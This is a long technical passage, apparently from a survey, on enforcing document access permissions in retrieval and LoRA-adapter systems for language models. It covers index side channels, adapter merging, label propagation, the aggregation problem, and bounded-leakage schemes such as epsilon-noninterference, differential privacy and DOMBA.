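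In *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*, Wang, Grubbs and colleagues later confirmed the effect in widely used software, including Elasticsearch and MySQL. In their tests, the score of one user's document fell when another user stored documents containing the same word. The query restricted the results to the first user's documents, but the word weights still came from the shared index. Several other systems didn't show the effect, apparently because they kept separate indexes for different customers. The software has changed since, so an organisation would have to repeat the test on its own version.

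The direct fix is to compute N and n only from documents that the user may read. Büttcher and Clarke tested this on 528,155 documents. Searches took 54 to 74 per cent longer when the user could read everything, but were 18 to 36 per cent faster when the user could read only a tenth, since the software had fewer documents to score. They describe an optimisation that removes nearly all the extra time. Wang and colleagues suggest taking the word frequencies from public data instead. This gives everyone the same weights, but public data is a poor guide to how common a secret code name is in the agency's reports.

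Many retrieval systems for language models compare vectors instead of words, as the pairwise gate does. If a public model produces the vectors, the similarity between a question and a passage doesn't depend on any other document. But some systems combine vector search with keyword search, which uses the word statistics again. Fast vector search can also have the same flaw as the cluster gate, because it often groups the stored vectors in advance and searches only the nearest groups. The agency can avoid this by keeping a separate index for each security domain, or by comparing the question with every permitted passage.

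### Measurements of permission filters

Recent guidance also favours early checks, mainly because a late one has no backup. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three arrangements for an insurance office, where an officer may see one claim but not the next:

| Arrangement | Main weakness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The search uses permission data stored with each passage | Changes in policy require many updates | Adequate if the permission data is reliable |
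| Each group of documents has its own store | Copies multiply when groups overlap | Strong, for the most sensitive documents |
| The software removes forbidden passages after the search | The store has already released them | Insufficient alone |

The office in the example uses the first arrangement for most documents and the third as a second check. If the first check works, the second removes nothing, so it reveals nothing. The second check is useful when someone has made a mistake in the first. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a similar trend towards checking permissions again just before the text reaches the model.

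*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, reports Budigi and Sirigiri's finding that when the database itself enforced permissions on each row, the rate at which customers received one another's data fell from 0.2 per cent to zero over 1,000 queries. A test of this size can't establish a rate of exactly zero, because a system that leaked on 0.3 per cent of queries would still pass it about one time in twenty. The fixed rule that the database applies to every row is a better reason for confidence. The result covers only documents the search returned, so it doesn't rule out leaks through word statistics.

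Filters that rely on a language model's judgment make many more mistakes. *ARBITER* (2025) tested several models that decide whether a user's role permits a request or an answer. Without a filter, accuracy was between 0.42 and 0.46. With a filter on the answers, Qwen2.5 reached 0.82, but DeepSeek-R1 reached only 0.52. Filtering both questions and answers worked better than filtering either alone. Such a filter could help where documents have no labels, but an agency whose reports are already labeled has little reason to use one instead of comparing labels with clearances.

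### Retrieval compared with training

Once the search satisfies these conditions, an organisation has two ways to use restricted data without breaking noninterference. It can train an adapter on each domain or retrieve documents from it. Wutschitz and colleagues compared retrieval with fine-tuning by having GPT-3 predict the abstracts of scientific articles. They treated the authors of an article as users who could read only their own papers. These are the perplexities for a collection of Elsevier articles, when the model had the first quarter of each abstract:

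| What the model could use | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Public training only | 10.5 |
| Fine-tuning on all articles, ignoring permissions | 10.3 |
| Retrieval from a random other author's articles | 10.7 |
| Retrieval from the authors' other articles | 9.5 |
| Retrieval from all the authors' articles, including this one | 7.8 |

Retrieval helped even when the authors had written nothing else on exactly the same subject. The lowest figure is less informative, because the model could look up the article whose abstract it was predicting. In a test on 50 abstracts, Wutschitz and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate model for each article, using the documents its authors could read. These models scored 8.4, and retrieval from the same documents scored 7.8.

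The fine-tuned models were probably weaker than they could have been. On a second collection, fine-tuning on all the articles made GPT-3 worse, raising its perplexity from 12.1 to 13.5. GPT-3 is also old, so these results are weak evidence about how the two methods compare today.

The stronger argument for retrieval is that it handles changes easily. To revoke Ana's access to one project file, the company changes the file's label, and her next search leaves it out. With adapters, the company has to retrain the adapter to make the same change. Retrieval also makes new reports available as soon as the software has indexed them, whereas an adapter contains nothing from them until its next training run.

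How quickly a change in access takes effect depends on how the company stores permissions. If each passage has its own list of readers, adding one person to a project with 2,000 reports of 50 passages each means updating 100,000 lists. If each passage is labeled only with its security domain, the company can update the person's access policy instead. Revocation must also cover copies. A passage that Ana retrieved yesterday may still be in a saved conversation. Unless the software checks permissions again when she continues that conversation, it will put the passage back into the model's input.

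Another advantage is that the system can list the documents behind an answer. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that a user can check this list before forwarding the answer to someone with fewer permissions. With an adapter, the system can at best identify the domain that influenced the answer, and that domain might contain thousands of reports.

But retrieval has the drawbacks that Tiwari and colleagues raised, longer inputs and shallower adaptation. If the software retrieves 20 passages of 500 tokens each, the model has to process 10,000 extra tokens, and do so again for other questions that need the same background. If an analyst asks how the agency's view of a port has changed over 4,000 reports, 20 passages can't represent them all. An adapter trained on all 4,000 may capture more of the general picture, although it could still get the details wrong.

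Tiwari and colleagues add that models sometimes make poor use of retrieved text unless developers fine-tune them for it. Their evidence comes from studies up to 2023, and current models are probably better at this. If a model still needs this fine-tuning, the agency can do it on public documents, since a model can learn to use retrieved text without seeing secret content.

Wutschitz and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the best of the designs they compared, partly because it needs only one model. They compared it with training a separate model for every group of users, not with training one adapter per domain, so the need for only one model is a less decisive advantage over adapters. Their argument about changing permissions still applies to adapters.

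Retrieval is therefore the better default for most restricted facts, especially when permissions change often or users need to see sources. Adapters are more useful for large, stable domains with their own terminology and style. The agency could use an adapter to capture how analysts write about shipping, and retrieval to supply the latest reports. The system would apply the same access policy before selecting either adapters or documents.

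## Combining several sources into one response

Suppose the gate picks two adapters for the Secret analyst's question about the shipping company, one trained on shipping reports and one on arms-trade reports. She is allowed to use both, so the software has to produce one response from them. The software can combine retrieved passages by placing them all in the model's input, and the model computes its answer from the whole text. Adapters are harder to combine because each was trained to work alone with the base model.

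### Four ways to combine adapters

The software has four main options:

- **Averaging activations.** Run both adapters side by side in every layer and average what they add to the layer's output.
- **Merging weights.** Compute one new adapter from the two and run that.
- **Mixing outputs.** Run the whole network once with each adapter and average the next-token probabilities.
- **Training on the combination.** Load a single adapter that the organisation trained on both bodies of data together.

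Averaging activations and merging weights are closer than they look. If x is the input to a layer, a LoRA adapter adds BAx to the layer's output. Averaging two adapters therefore gives

```
Wx + ½(B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x)  =  (W + ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)) x
```

The right-hand side is what a merged adapter would compute if the merge averaged the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. The results differ only when the merge combines the adapters in another way. For example, some software averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately. Suppose each matrix is a single number, with B₁ = 2, A₁ = 3, B₂ = 4 and A₂ = 1. The products are 6 and 4, whose average is 5, but the averaged matrices are 3 and 2, whose product is 6. Other merges discard small entries or compress the result to the size of one adapter.

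For output mixing, Tiwari and colleagues weight each expert by how well it has predicted the text so far. Write L_j for the probability that expert j gives to that text. If no expert is more likely than another at the start, Bayes' rule gives

```
w_j      =  L_j / (sum of L_i over the chosen experts i)
p(next)  =  sum of w_j p_j(next)
```

Suppose the shipping expert gives the text so far a probability of 0.02 and the arms expert gives it 0.01. Their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If the shipping expert gives "north" a probability of 0.6 as the next word and the arms expert gives it 0.3, the mixture gives it

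```
(2/3 × 0.6) + (1/3 × 0.3)  =  0.5
```

If the software then draws "north", the two probabilities for the text become 0.012 and 0.003, and the weights shift to 4/5 and 1/5. The expert that better predicts the text gains weight, even though no component was trained to choose it.

The weights can shift too far toward one expert. If two experts start with equal weights and one gives each of the next ten tokens twice the probability the other does, the weaker expert's weight falls to about 0.1 per cent. The formula treats a single expert as right for the whole text, so it suits questions about one domain better than questions that need two.

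A mixed probability also lies between the experts' own probabilities. Suppose an arms report says that a crate travelled on a ship called the Marta, and a shipping report says where the Marta docked. Neither expert alone has enough information to predict where the crate landed, so averaging their answers won't identify the port. The model might still produce the port if it first writes that the crate was on the Marta, because the shipping expert then has the ship's name in its input.

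### What each method costs in accuracy

Tiwari and colleagues compared output mixing with weight merging, using GPT-2 and their 50 Reddit forums. For merging, they turned the gate's scores into weights that sum to 1. In the earlier example, the scores of 0.77 for Ports and 0.73 for Weather would give weights of 0.51 and 0.49. These weights would stay the same however badly one adapter predicted the user's text. Output mixing lowered perplexity by up to 38 per cent compared with the base model, and weight merging by up to 29 per cent.

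The model fine-tuned on all 50 forums lowered perplexity by 48 per cent, which is a useful third figure. That model is insecure for most users, but someone who is allowed to read every forum could use it safely, and for that person it amounts to training on the combination. Merging does have one advantage over mixing, because it runs the network once for each token instead of once per expert for each token.

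Combining adapters helps most when no single permitted domain fits the question. When Tiwari and colleagues blocked access to the forum that the test text came from, two to four adapters gave the best results. With enough other forums accessible, the greatest improvement was only 8 per cent lower than with that forum available. When that forum was accessible along with many others, one adapter was often enough.

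In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) tested three of the four methods on newer models with LoRA adapters. Their Activate design averages activations, Merge combines weights, and Union trains an adapter on each combination of domains. For Merge, they tried several published algorithms and kept one that uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a matrix with a smaller one.

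They measured how much accuracy on a domain's questions dropped when the software loaded adapters for other domains instead of the permitted ones. A gap of 0.20 means that the permitted adapters answered 20 more questions in every hundred correctly. These are the average gaps for Llama 3.1 8B when the user could read two domains:

| Questions | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
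| WMDP, hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| RCV1, news articles | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

When the user had access to only one domain, the gap on SimpleQA reached about 0.50. Adding a second domain therefore removed more than half of the adapters' contribution under Activate and Merge, but none of it under Union. A small gap here means that the model is less useful, not that it leaks information, because all three designs load only adapters that the user is allowed to use.

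With more than two domains, Activate got so much worse that Merge overtook it. Merge also declined as domains were added, but Union kept its gap even with more than four. Union's drawback is the training it requires. If ten domains needed an adapter for every combination, the organisation would train 1,023 adapters and use each domain's data in 512 of them. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to use far fewer combinations. Even so, deleting one report means retraining every Union adapter that was trained on it.

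An organisation could reasonably train Union adapters for its most common combinations and mix outputs for the rest. It doesn't need to use one method for all users, since the methods are safe for the same reason.

### Why merged adapters interfere

The losses may occur because adapters change the same parameters in conflicting directions. If so, merging directions more carefully should reduce the losses. *PermDoRA*, from June 2026, tests this with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that separates an update's direction from its size. It compares ordinary averaging with a method that averages directions and sizes separately, so that a large update can't dominate the direction of the result.

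The two merges performed almost identically. For pairs of SimpleQA domains, accuracy was 0.0053 with either method on Llama, and 0.0124 and 0.0123 on Mistral. The angle between two updates also poorly predicted how well their merger worked. *PermDoRA* attributes the interference to the combined changes passing through the network's nonlinear steps after the merge.

For example, suppose a unit in the network outputs max(0, z − 1), where z is its input. For a certain ship's name, the shipping adapter raises z from 0 to 2, so the unit outputs 1. The arms adapter leaves z at 0. The averaged adapter raises z only to 1, so the output falls to 0, even though the two adapters did not push z in opposite directions. Adding the updates instead of averaging them would preserve this signal but could create false ones. If each adapter raises z from 0 to 0.6 for some other word, neither activates the unit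 alone, but their sum does. Output mixing avoids both problems because each adapter runs in its own copy of the network.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation than it first appears. Both merges on Llama had an accuracy of only about half a per cent, and we can learn little from two failed merges about what makes a merge succeed. The paper's tables also give different figures for how much a single adapter adds on SimpleQA, 0.011 in one and 0.118 in another that covers three selected domains, so it's unclear how much accuracy was lost in merging.

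*PermDoRA* describes the updates in practice as nearly collinear, or pointing in almost the same direction. *Mostly Reading* (2026) found that updates from adapters trained on individual documents were instead nearly at right angles on average, with a mean cosine of 0.0066 across 11,175 pairs. The adapters in *PermDoRA* build on a shared, already trained adapter, which may give them a common direction that the document adapters lack.

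Other results also suggest that the merge formula isn't the main problem. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) compares four ways to merge the adapters for five retrieved documents, including simple averaging and two methods that drop some entries. Their scores were within about one point of each other on every data set, and the paper attributes the problem to combining independently trained adapters at all. *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* (Chen et al., 2026) likewise concludes that reused adapters rely more on shallow pattern matching than on logically integrating the knowledge they contain. An analyst who needs the system to connect a crate in one domain with a ship in another would probably do better with a Union adapter, or with retrieval of both reports.

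### AC-LoRA from question to answer

*AC-LoRA* (Lazier, Dhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete chatbot for companies that selects and combines LoRA adapters. The system trains a separate adapter on each set of documents that has its own permissions, and stores an embedding of those documents, a vector that represents their content. The similarity between these embeddings and the question determines which permitted adapters the system uses and how much weight each one gets, so no gate needs training.

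An unofficial summary of *AC-LoRA* on the website Paper Notes gives more detail. According to this summary, the system does the following with each question:

1. Compute an embedding of the question.
2. Restrict the search to documents that the user may read.
3. Find the most similar documents and note which adapter each belongs to.
4. Average the similarity scores for each adapter, and drop adapters below a threshold.
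5. Convert the remaining scores into weights that sum to 1.
6. Run the chosen adapters and combine their results by weight.

Suppose the search finds two shipping documents with similarities of 0.80 and 0.70 and one arms document with 0.55. The shipping adapter scores 0.75, the average of its two documents, and the arms adapter scores 0.55. Step 5 converts these scores to weights with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The weights are 0.55 for shipping and 0.45 for arms. With two scores between 0 and 1, the weights can't be more uneven than 0.73 and 0.27. Unless the software rescales the scores first, the threshold in step 4 affects the answer more than the weights do.

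Lazier and colleagues describe merging responses, but in the summary the merging happens inside the network's layers, which would make it weighted averaging of activations. Both versions satisfy noninterference if the earlier steps do.

Lazier and colleagues claim a strong guarantee of isolation. The adapters themselves support this claim, because each is trained on a single body of documents and the usual conditions on the base model and shared settings can be met.

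The stored embeddings need more care because the software computes them from restricted documents. *LoRAWeaver* (2026), which selects adapters by comparing the question with one average vector per adapter and layer, warns that even these averages may preserve information about the data behind them. AC-LoRA keeps embeddings of the documents themselves, so someone who copied the store could test guesses about what a particular report says. Each embedding should therefore carry its document's label. The summary describes one shared store for all domains. As a single object, that store carries the join of all their labels, so a process that reads it to answer the Secret analyst would need an exemption from the write rule. A separate store for each domain would make that exemption unnecessary.

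The permission check in step 2 has to come before the ranking, as in any retrieval system. Some vector-search libraries accept a permission filter with the query but apply it only after fetching a fixed number of nearest records. An organisation has to read the library's code to see when the filter is applied, because the query looks the same either way.

The weights must also come from permitted documents. *Task-Aware LoRA Adapter Composition via Similarity Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes a method that has no access control and could leak information if access control were added carelessly. The method totals the similarity scores of retrieved records for each adapter, converts the totals into shares, and keeps the smallest group of adapters that together hold 90 per cent. Suppose the store is small enough for the search to return every record, and three permitted adapters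 have totals of 6, 3 and 1. The method keeps the adapters with 6 and 3. If a restricted adapter with a total of 40 is added, it holds 80 per cent and the first permitted adapter holds 12 per cent, so the method keeps only those two. Removing the restricted adapter at this point leaves the user with one adapter instead of two. AC-LoRA avoids this as long as steps 3 to 5 use only the records that passed step 2.

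One feature in the summary does break noninterference. The system also searches all documents regardless of permission, and if the best match belongs to an adapter the user may not load, it tells the user that more relevant information may exist. The Secret analyst could use this hint to find out which companies appear in Top Secret reports, just as they could use a refusal that depends on whether a restricted report exists.

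A check on which adapters generated the answer would miss this leak. Jayaraman and colleagues define access control as correct if every response comes only from parameters that the user's own domains changed or that belong to no domain. The answer beside the hint meets that definition. So would an answer from permitted adapters if a gate had used restricted data to choose them. Noninterference is stricter because it covers everything the user observes.

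The company could switch the hint off, or it could write a short description of each domain that all staff may read and base the hint on how well the question matches that description. The analyst would then learn from the hint that a team working on arms deals exists, which she may already know, but nothing about the contents of its files.

Lazier and colleagues report that AC-LoRA matched or exceeded leading methods of mixing LoRA adapters on two data sets, identified in the summary as RepLiQA (questions about documents) and FlanV2 (instruction tasks). According to the summary, using up to three adapters worked best, and removing the threshold brought in irrelevant adapters and made answers worse. These experiments measure answer quality, and the security analysis, as summarized, doesn't cover deliberate attempts to get past the permission filter, so confidence in the isolation has to come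 from the design.

### The label of a combined response

None of the four methods weakens the isolation proof when every source is permitted, because the proof already covers how the software combines adapters. With output mixing, for example, the weights and the next-token probabilities depend only on the base model, the permitted adapters and the text so far. Changing a Top Secret report alters none of these, so it can't alter the mixture. Including an unpermitted expert, even with a small weight, would break the equality and require a weaker guarantee.

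The proof shows that a response is safe for the person who asked, but not that it is safe for her colleagues. In AdapterSwap, Fleshman and colleagues let each adapter inherit the access categories of its training data, and a response must likewise inherit the labels of the adapters that produced it. If an analyst cleared for Secret/{A,B} gets an answer from a Secret/{A} adapter and a Secret/{B} adapter, the answer's label is the join of the two, Secret/{A,B}, so she can't forward it to a colleague who is cleared only for Secret/{A}.

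The label should include B even when the B expert hardly contributed to the response. Suppose the software dropped B from the label whenever the B expert's weight was below 1 per cent. That weight depends on how well the B expert predicted the text, and so on the B reports. A colleague who received the answer would therefore learn that the B reports fitted the question badly. Denning described this kind of leak as an implicit flow.

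The same reasoning applies to the gate. Suppose the gate compares the question with both domains and loads only the A adapter. The answer contains no text from B, but if someone had filed a B report on the company, the gate might have loaded the B adapter too. The answer therefore depends on B and should still be labeled Secret/{A,B}. For an analyst with access to 50 domains, every answer would carry the join of all 50 labels, and she could share her answers with almost nobody.

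The practical solution is for the analyst to choose the readers before asking. She tells the system that the answer is for a colleague cleared for Secret/{A}, and the system removes B from her access policy for that request. The gate, the weights and the adapters then depend only on A. Bhatt and colleagues proposed the same rule for emails.

She also has to start a new conversation. If an earlier answer that drew on B is still in the model's input, the new answer depends on it, whichever adapters the software loads. Her own question can also carry B information, for example if she names a port she learned about from a B report. The software can track the label of a saved answer, but it can't determine where she learned something she types herself.

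If a document needs material from both compartments, the assistant can write it in parts. It writes the A paragraphs with only A in the access policy and no B text in the input, and writes the B paragraphs separately. The colleague can have the A paragraphs. Any paragraph that draws on both compartments is still labelled with their join, and releasing it to him would require an authorised declassification.

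### Facts that are more sensitive together

Sometimes even the join of the sources' labels is too low for the combined answer. Suppose one Secret report records extra fuel deliveries to a naval base, another says the base has cancelled leave for the second week of June, and a third says it has hired tugs for the 12th. Together they reveal an operation's date, which is Top Secret. The join of three Secret labels is still Secret, so the system will show the combined answer to an analyst cleared only for Secret.

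Security specialists call this the aggregation problem. Noninterference doesn't address it, because the analyst inferred the date from reports that she was allowed to read. Quantity alone can have a similar effect. A full telephone directory shows how large each department is and who works on what, even though each employee's number may be Unclassified on its own.

People could always combine reports themselves, but a model can combine thousands in response to a casual question. The risk also depends on how the system combines its sources. If Chen et al. are right, merging reused adapters will seldom connect facts from different domains. A Union adapter or a set of retrieved passages is more likely to connect them. The methods that give analysts the most useful answers are therefore also the most likely to reveal something that no single report contains.

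The agency could label a Union adapter higher than the join of its training data. For example, it could store an adapter trained on several Secret domains as Top Secret, so that Secret analysts would have to use the separate adapters. The Bell-LaPadula rules allow this, since a process may always write to a higher label. But this only makes the inference more laborious because, as Denning argued about rules against combining, someone allowed to have both pieces can put them together somewhere else. Limiting how many directory entries each person may request has the same weakness, because two people can pool their entries.

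Raising the label of one of the facts works better. If the agency marks the report on the tugs Top Secret, the Secret analyst no longer has all three facts. The harbour staff who need that report must then get a higher clearance or work without it, and someone has to notice the dangerous combination before it appears in a response. The agency must also retrain any Secret adapter that was trained on the report.

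A filter that compares each Secret answer with the Top Secret archive and blocks any that match would itself violate noninterference, even if it needed less foresight. If the analyst proposes 11 June and gets an answer, then proposes 12 June and gets blocked, the block confirms the second date. A safer rule sends every answer that combines fuel deliveries with staff leave to a human reviewer, whether or not an operation is planned. Sending an answer to review then reveals nothing about the Top Secret archive, though the reviewer's decision still could.

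## Allowing restricted data a bounded influence

Under strict noninterference, the Secret analyst's answers cannot draw on Top Secret reports even for how the agency writes, what its abbreviations mean or how it sets out an assessment. If most of the archive is restricted, the loss can be large. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) measured it on recipes, with ten kinds of dish as access levels. Separate models for each kind of dish had a perplexity of 27.9 on new recipes of that kind, while a single model trained on all the recipes had 15.6. Much of what a model learns from one kind of dish evidently helps with the others.

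Several weaker guarantees let restricted data affect answers, but only by a limited amount.

### A limit on how much an answer may change

Tiwari and colleagues generalise their strict definition to what they call ε-noninterference. Take any two training sets D and D′ that agree on every domain in the access policy a. For every query x and every set O of possible responses, the definition requires

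```
e^(−ε)  ≤  P(M_D(a, x) is in O) / P(M_D′(a, x) is in O)  ≤  e^ε
```

At ε = 0, the two probabilities must be equal, which is strict noninterference. At ε = 0.1, the Top Secret archive can make a response at most 1.105 times as likely as it would be with an empty archive.

That limit is tight for one answer, but it loosens as the analyst asks more questions. The basic composition bound multiplies the factors, so 100 answers allow a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the archive holds a report on the shipping company. One answer can raise this to at most 0.11 per cent, but 100 answers could raise it to 96 per cent. This is the worst case, in which every answer supports the same conclusion as strongly as the limit allows, and more precise accounting methods give lower totals. The agency still has to count answers, and count them jointly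 for analysts who might share what they learn.

The definition limits harmless skills learned from restricted data as tightly as it limits secrets. With ε = 0.1, a 100-token response can be at most 1.105 times as likely as it would be without the restricted domains, so its perplexity can fall by only 0.1 per cent. If the limit applied to each token instead, perplexity could fall by almost 10 per cent, but a 100-token response with that reduction would be about 22,000 times as likely as it would be without the restricted domains.

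A narrower guarantee considers changes to only one restricted domain at a time, which allows restricted data more influence. If fifty departments write in the same style, the model can still learn that style from the other 49 after one department's archive is emptied. A fact that only one department holds still gets the full protection. Tiwari and colleagues note that PATE and SubMix, two earlier methods that combine predictions from several models, fit this narrower case, and they leave the design of methods for their own definition to future work.

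### Protection for records and for domains

Differential privacy limits the same kind of ratio, but it compares training sets that differ in a single record. The common version also allows a small extra probability, δ. To achieve differential privacy, training software clips each record's gradient to limit how far that record can move the parameters, then adds random noise.

Under the basic bound, a guarantee of ε for each record becomes kε for a group of k records. Tiwari and colleagues cite studies that fine-tuned GPT-2 with ε = 8 for each record and lost between 1 and 40 per cent of its accuracy. Their Reddit domains contain from 3,000 to 900,000 records. For a domain of 3,000, the bound becomes 24,000, and e^24,000 has more than 10,000 digits. The guarantee therefore no longer rules out the model leaking the whole domain, though this doesn't show that it does. To get ε = 8 for the whole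 domain from this bound, the agency would need an ε below 0.003 for each record, which would require far more noise.

The difference matters because departments repeat their secrets. If 300 reports mention an operation's name, a model can learn the name without depending much on any one report. Segal and colleagues raise this objection to using differential privacy for access control. The method also limits what every user gets from the data, including users cleared to read all of it. Tiwari and colleagues think it is better suited to services with millions of users, where each user's data is a separate domain and training an adapter for each one would cost too much.

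### Protecting answers instead of weights

Differentially private training protects records even from someone who steals the weights file. An organisation can instead try to protect only the answers, since those are all the analyst sees. This approach, called private prediction, leaves the weights as sensitive as the data, and every answer uses up part of a privacy budget.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a version that needs no training. The software puts each private record into its own copy of the prompt, and the model predicts the next token for every copy. A differentially private rule combines the predictions into one token, which the software adds to all the copies before repeating the process. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the influence of chosen tokens in the input, such as the names in a document that the model paraphrases. The paper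 reports perplexity six times lower than that of related methods.

For fine-tuned models, *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) compares its method with an earlier one, PMixED. PMixED trains several experts on separate parts of the data, moves each expert's predictions towards those of a public model, and averages the results. A fixed budget spread over more tokens leaves less for each, so the predictions have to move closer to the public model's.

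Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's method trains 128 adapters, each on about half of the records, and secretly picks one as the real adapter. All the adapters predict every token. The software adds noise to the real adapter's prediction according to how much the predictions differ, then releases a token. On new text, all the adapters agreed on 83 per cent of predictions, and these need no noise.

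The comparison used GPT-2 and a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both methods had to guarantee that someone guessing whether a record was in the training data would be right at most 73 per cent of the time. These are the shares of next tokens that each system predicted correctly, under the reading of PMixED's budget that favours it most:

| System | Budget for 100 tokens | Budget for a million tokens |
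|---|---|---|
| Public model | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| PMixED | 26.4% | 24.5% |
| 128 voting adapters | about 30.9% | about 30.9% |

The voting method is much more accurate, but it conceals only which records trained the real adapter and can still reveal their contents. In one test, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made half of the adapters reproduce a planted word. With enough noise, the output no longer revealed whether the real adapter was one of them, but the system still produced the word about half the time either way.

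That could be adequate if the secret is whether a patient took part in a study. It wouldn't protect a Top Secret report, because the analyst could read the text itself. A fact that appears in 30 reports would be in the training data of nearly every adapter, so the adapters could all vote for it and the software would add no noise. ε-noninterference with a small ε would forbid both outcomes, since a system without those reports would be very unlikely to produce the same text.

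### How DOMBA combines two models

Segal and colleagues designed DOMBA for access levels with many documents each. Its idea is to produce only what two separately trained models both find likely:

1. Assign each access level at random to one of two groups, and train one model on each group. Call the models M₁ and M₂.
2. For each access level, take the model whose group did not include it and fine-tune a copy on that level's documents. Both models that serve these users have then learned from the documents they may read.
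3. When a user asks a question, run both models and keep the smaller of the two probabilities for each possible next token.
4. Rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

In step 3, the software actually compares relative probabilities, which it calculates by dividing each probability by the geometric mean of that model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Dividing makes almost no difference to the comparison if the models agree about nearly all of a large vocabulary, as in the following example.

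Suppose a Top Secret report names Varna as the shipping company's port, and only M₁'s group contains that report. The Secret analyst asks where the company's ships dock:

| Next word | M₁ | M₂ | Smaller value | DOMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varna | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Rotterdam | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Hamburg | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| All other words | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

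An ordinary average would give Varna a probability of 0.305. DOMBA keeps it at 0.02 because M₂ has learned nothing that connects the company with Varna.

Segal and colleagues measure a token's exposure by dividing its relative probability in one model by its relative probability in another. They prove that no token's exposure in the combined model, compared with either M₁ or M₂, exceeds a number γ. This number is small when the two models agree about most of the vocabulary. They also show that no other way of combining the models could guarantee a better limit. If a token's exposure over the base model is α in M₁ and β in M₂, it follows that

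```
exposure of the combined model over the base model  ≤  γ × min(α, β)
```

For example, if α is 60, β is 1.2 and γ is 2, the combined exposure is at most 2.4.

The theorem limits how likely the secret word itself is to appear, but restricted data can still affect the rest of the answer. Suppose that, without the Top Secret report, M₁ would give the same probabilities as M₂. DOMBA would then give "all other words" a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.24. If the analyst asks a hundred times, she can expect about 24 answers that name none of the three ports, compared with 10 if the report didn't exist. If she knows both figures, she could infer that the restricted archive contains something relevant, even though Varna hardly ever appears. For a single word, ε-noninterference holds here only if ε is at least 0.89.

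### When both models have learned the secret

Segal and colleagues tested DOMBA with a 117-million-parameter GPT model from 2018. Besides the recipes, they used reviews of 50 films, with each film as an access level. Distinctive ingredients and actors' names stood in for secrets. An attacker tried to tell these from substitutes of the same kind, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Perplexity is for new documents at the levels used in training:

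| System | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, films | Attack score, recipes | Attack score, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all levels | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| SubMix | 25.4 | 48.5 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| A model for each level | 27.9 | 54.2 | not tested | not tested |

DOMBA was nearly as accurate as the insecure model and leaked much less. Its highest observed exposure was 4.69, compared with about 13 billion for an ordinary average of the models. But an attack on the films still scored 0.62, which is above chance.

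Part of this leak may come from how Segal and colleagues grouped the levels. The protection depends on at least one model not having learned the secret, so levels that share secrets have to be in the same group. In the experiments, they assigned levels to groups at random, but actors often appear in several films, so both models could have learned the same names. They also planted random phrases in the training data and found that DOMBA barely memorised them, but each phrase belonged to a single level, so this test could not reveal the problem.

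The port example shows what happens when M₂'s group also contains information about Varna. M₁ still gives Varna a probability of 0.60:

| Probability of Varna in M₂ | Probability of Varna in DOMBA |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the last row the two models are identical, so combining them changes nothing. The theorem still holds, but it allows a combined exposure of up to 120 if both exposures over the base model are 60 and γ is 2. Even in the middle row, where M₂ has only partial evidence, the combined model is more likely than M₂ to name Varna.

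To avoid this, an organisation would have to find out which levels share secrets and keep every connected set of levels together. If A shares a secret with B, and B shares a different one with C, all three belong in one group. Segal and colleagues expect that most organisations could still form two separate groups, because their documents cover diverse topics, but they haven't tested this. It looks harder for an intelligence agency, because its analysts write many Top Secret reports by combining material from lower levels and several compartments. A weekly briefing that draws on every compartment would connect them all into one group, leaving none for a second. The agency would also have to check again as new reports arrive, because one report can connect groups that were separate when training began.

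### Whether a small leak is acceptable

Jayaraman and colleagues reject this approach. They argue that a system either achieves access control or does not, so probabilistic methods such as differential privacy are unsatisfactory. Segal and colleagues concede that DOMBA isn't perfectly secure, but argue that it leaks too little for an attacker to extract useful information, while separate models lose too much accuracy.

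Jayaraman and colleagues are right about clearances. The analyst's clearance doesn't entitle her to even a small chance of reading a Top Secret report, and a low average rate of disclosure isn't enough if one disclosure would endanger a source. Their argument is weaker for a company that merely prefers its departments not to read one another's drafts. Such a company may reasonably accept a small leak to get a much better model.

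An agency could treat a bounded leak as declassification. The owner of the Top Secret data would authorise the release of a limited amount of information in advance, and the process serving the model would need an exemption from the write rule. The exemption policy would have to specify ε, the number of answers and who shares the budget. With ε = 0.1 for each answer and a total budget of 1, the analyst gets ten answers, after which the system has to stop using restricted data for her. That limit would probably be impractical for an assistant that people consult all day.

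### Certifying a model for release

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher. Training a new model this way on the protected answers would keep the budget from running out, since only the answers used in training would count against it. Segal and colleagues suggest something similar for DOMBA, to avoid running two models.

The agency might also try distillation without a privacy budget. A Top Secret teacher model writes training text, cleared reviewers delete anything sensitive, and the agency trains a student model on the rest and gives it to Secret users. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, the text inherits the teacher's label, and the student inherits the text's label. Giving the student to Secret users is therefore declassification, and someone has to certify that it is safe.

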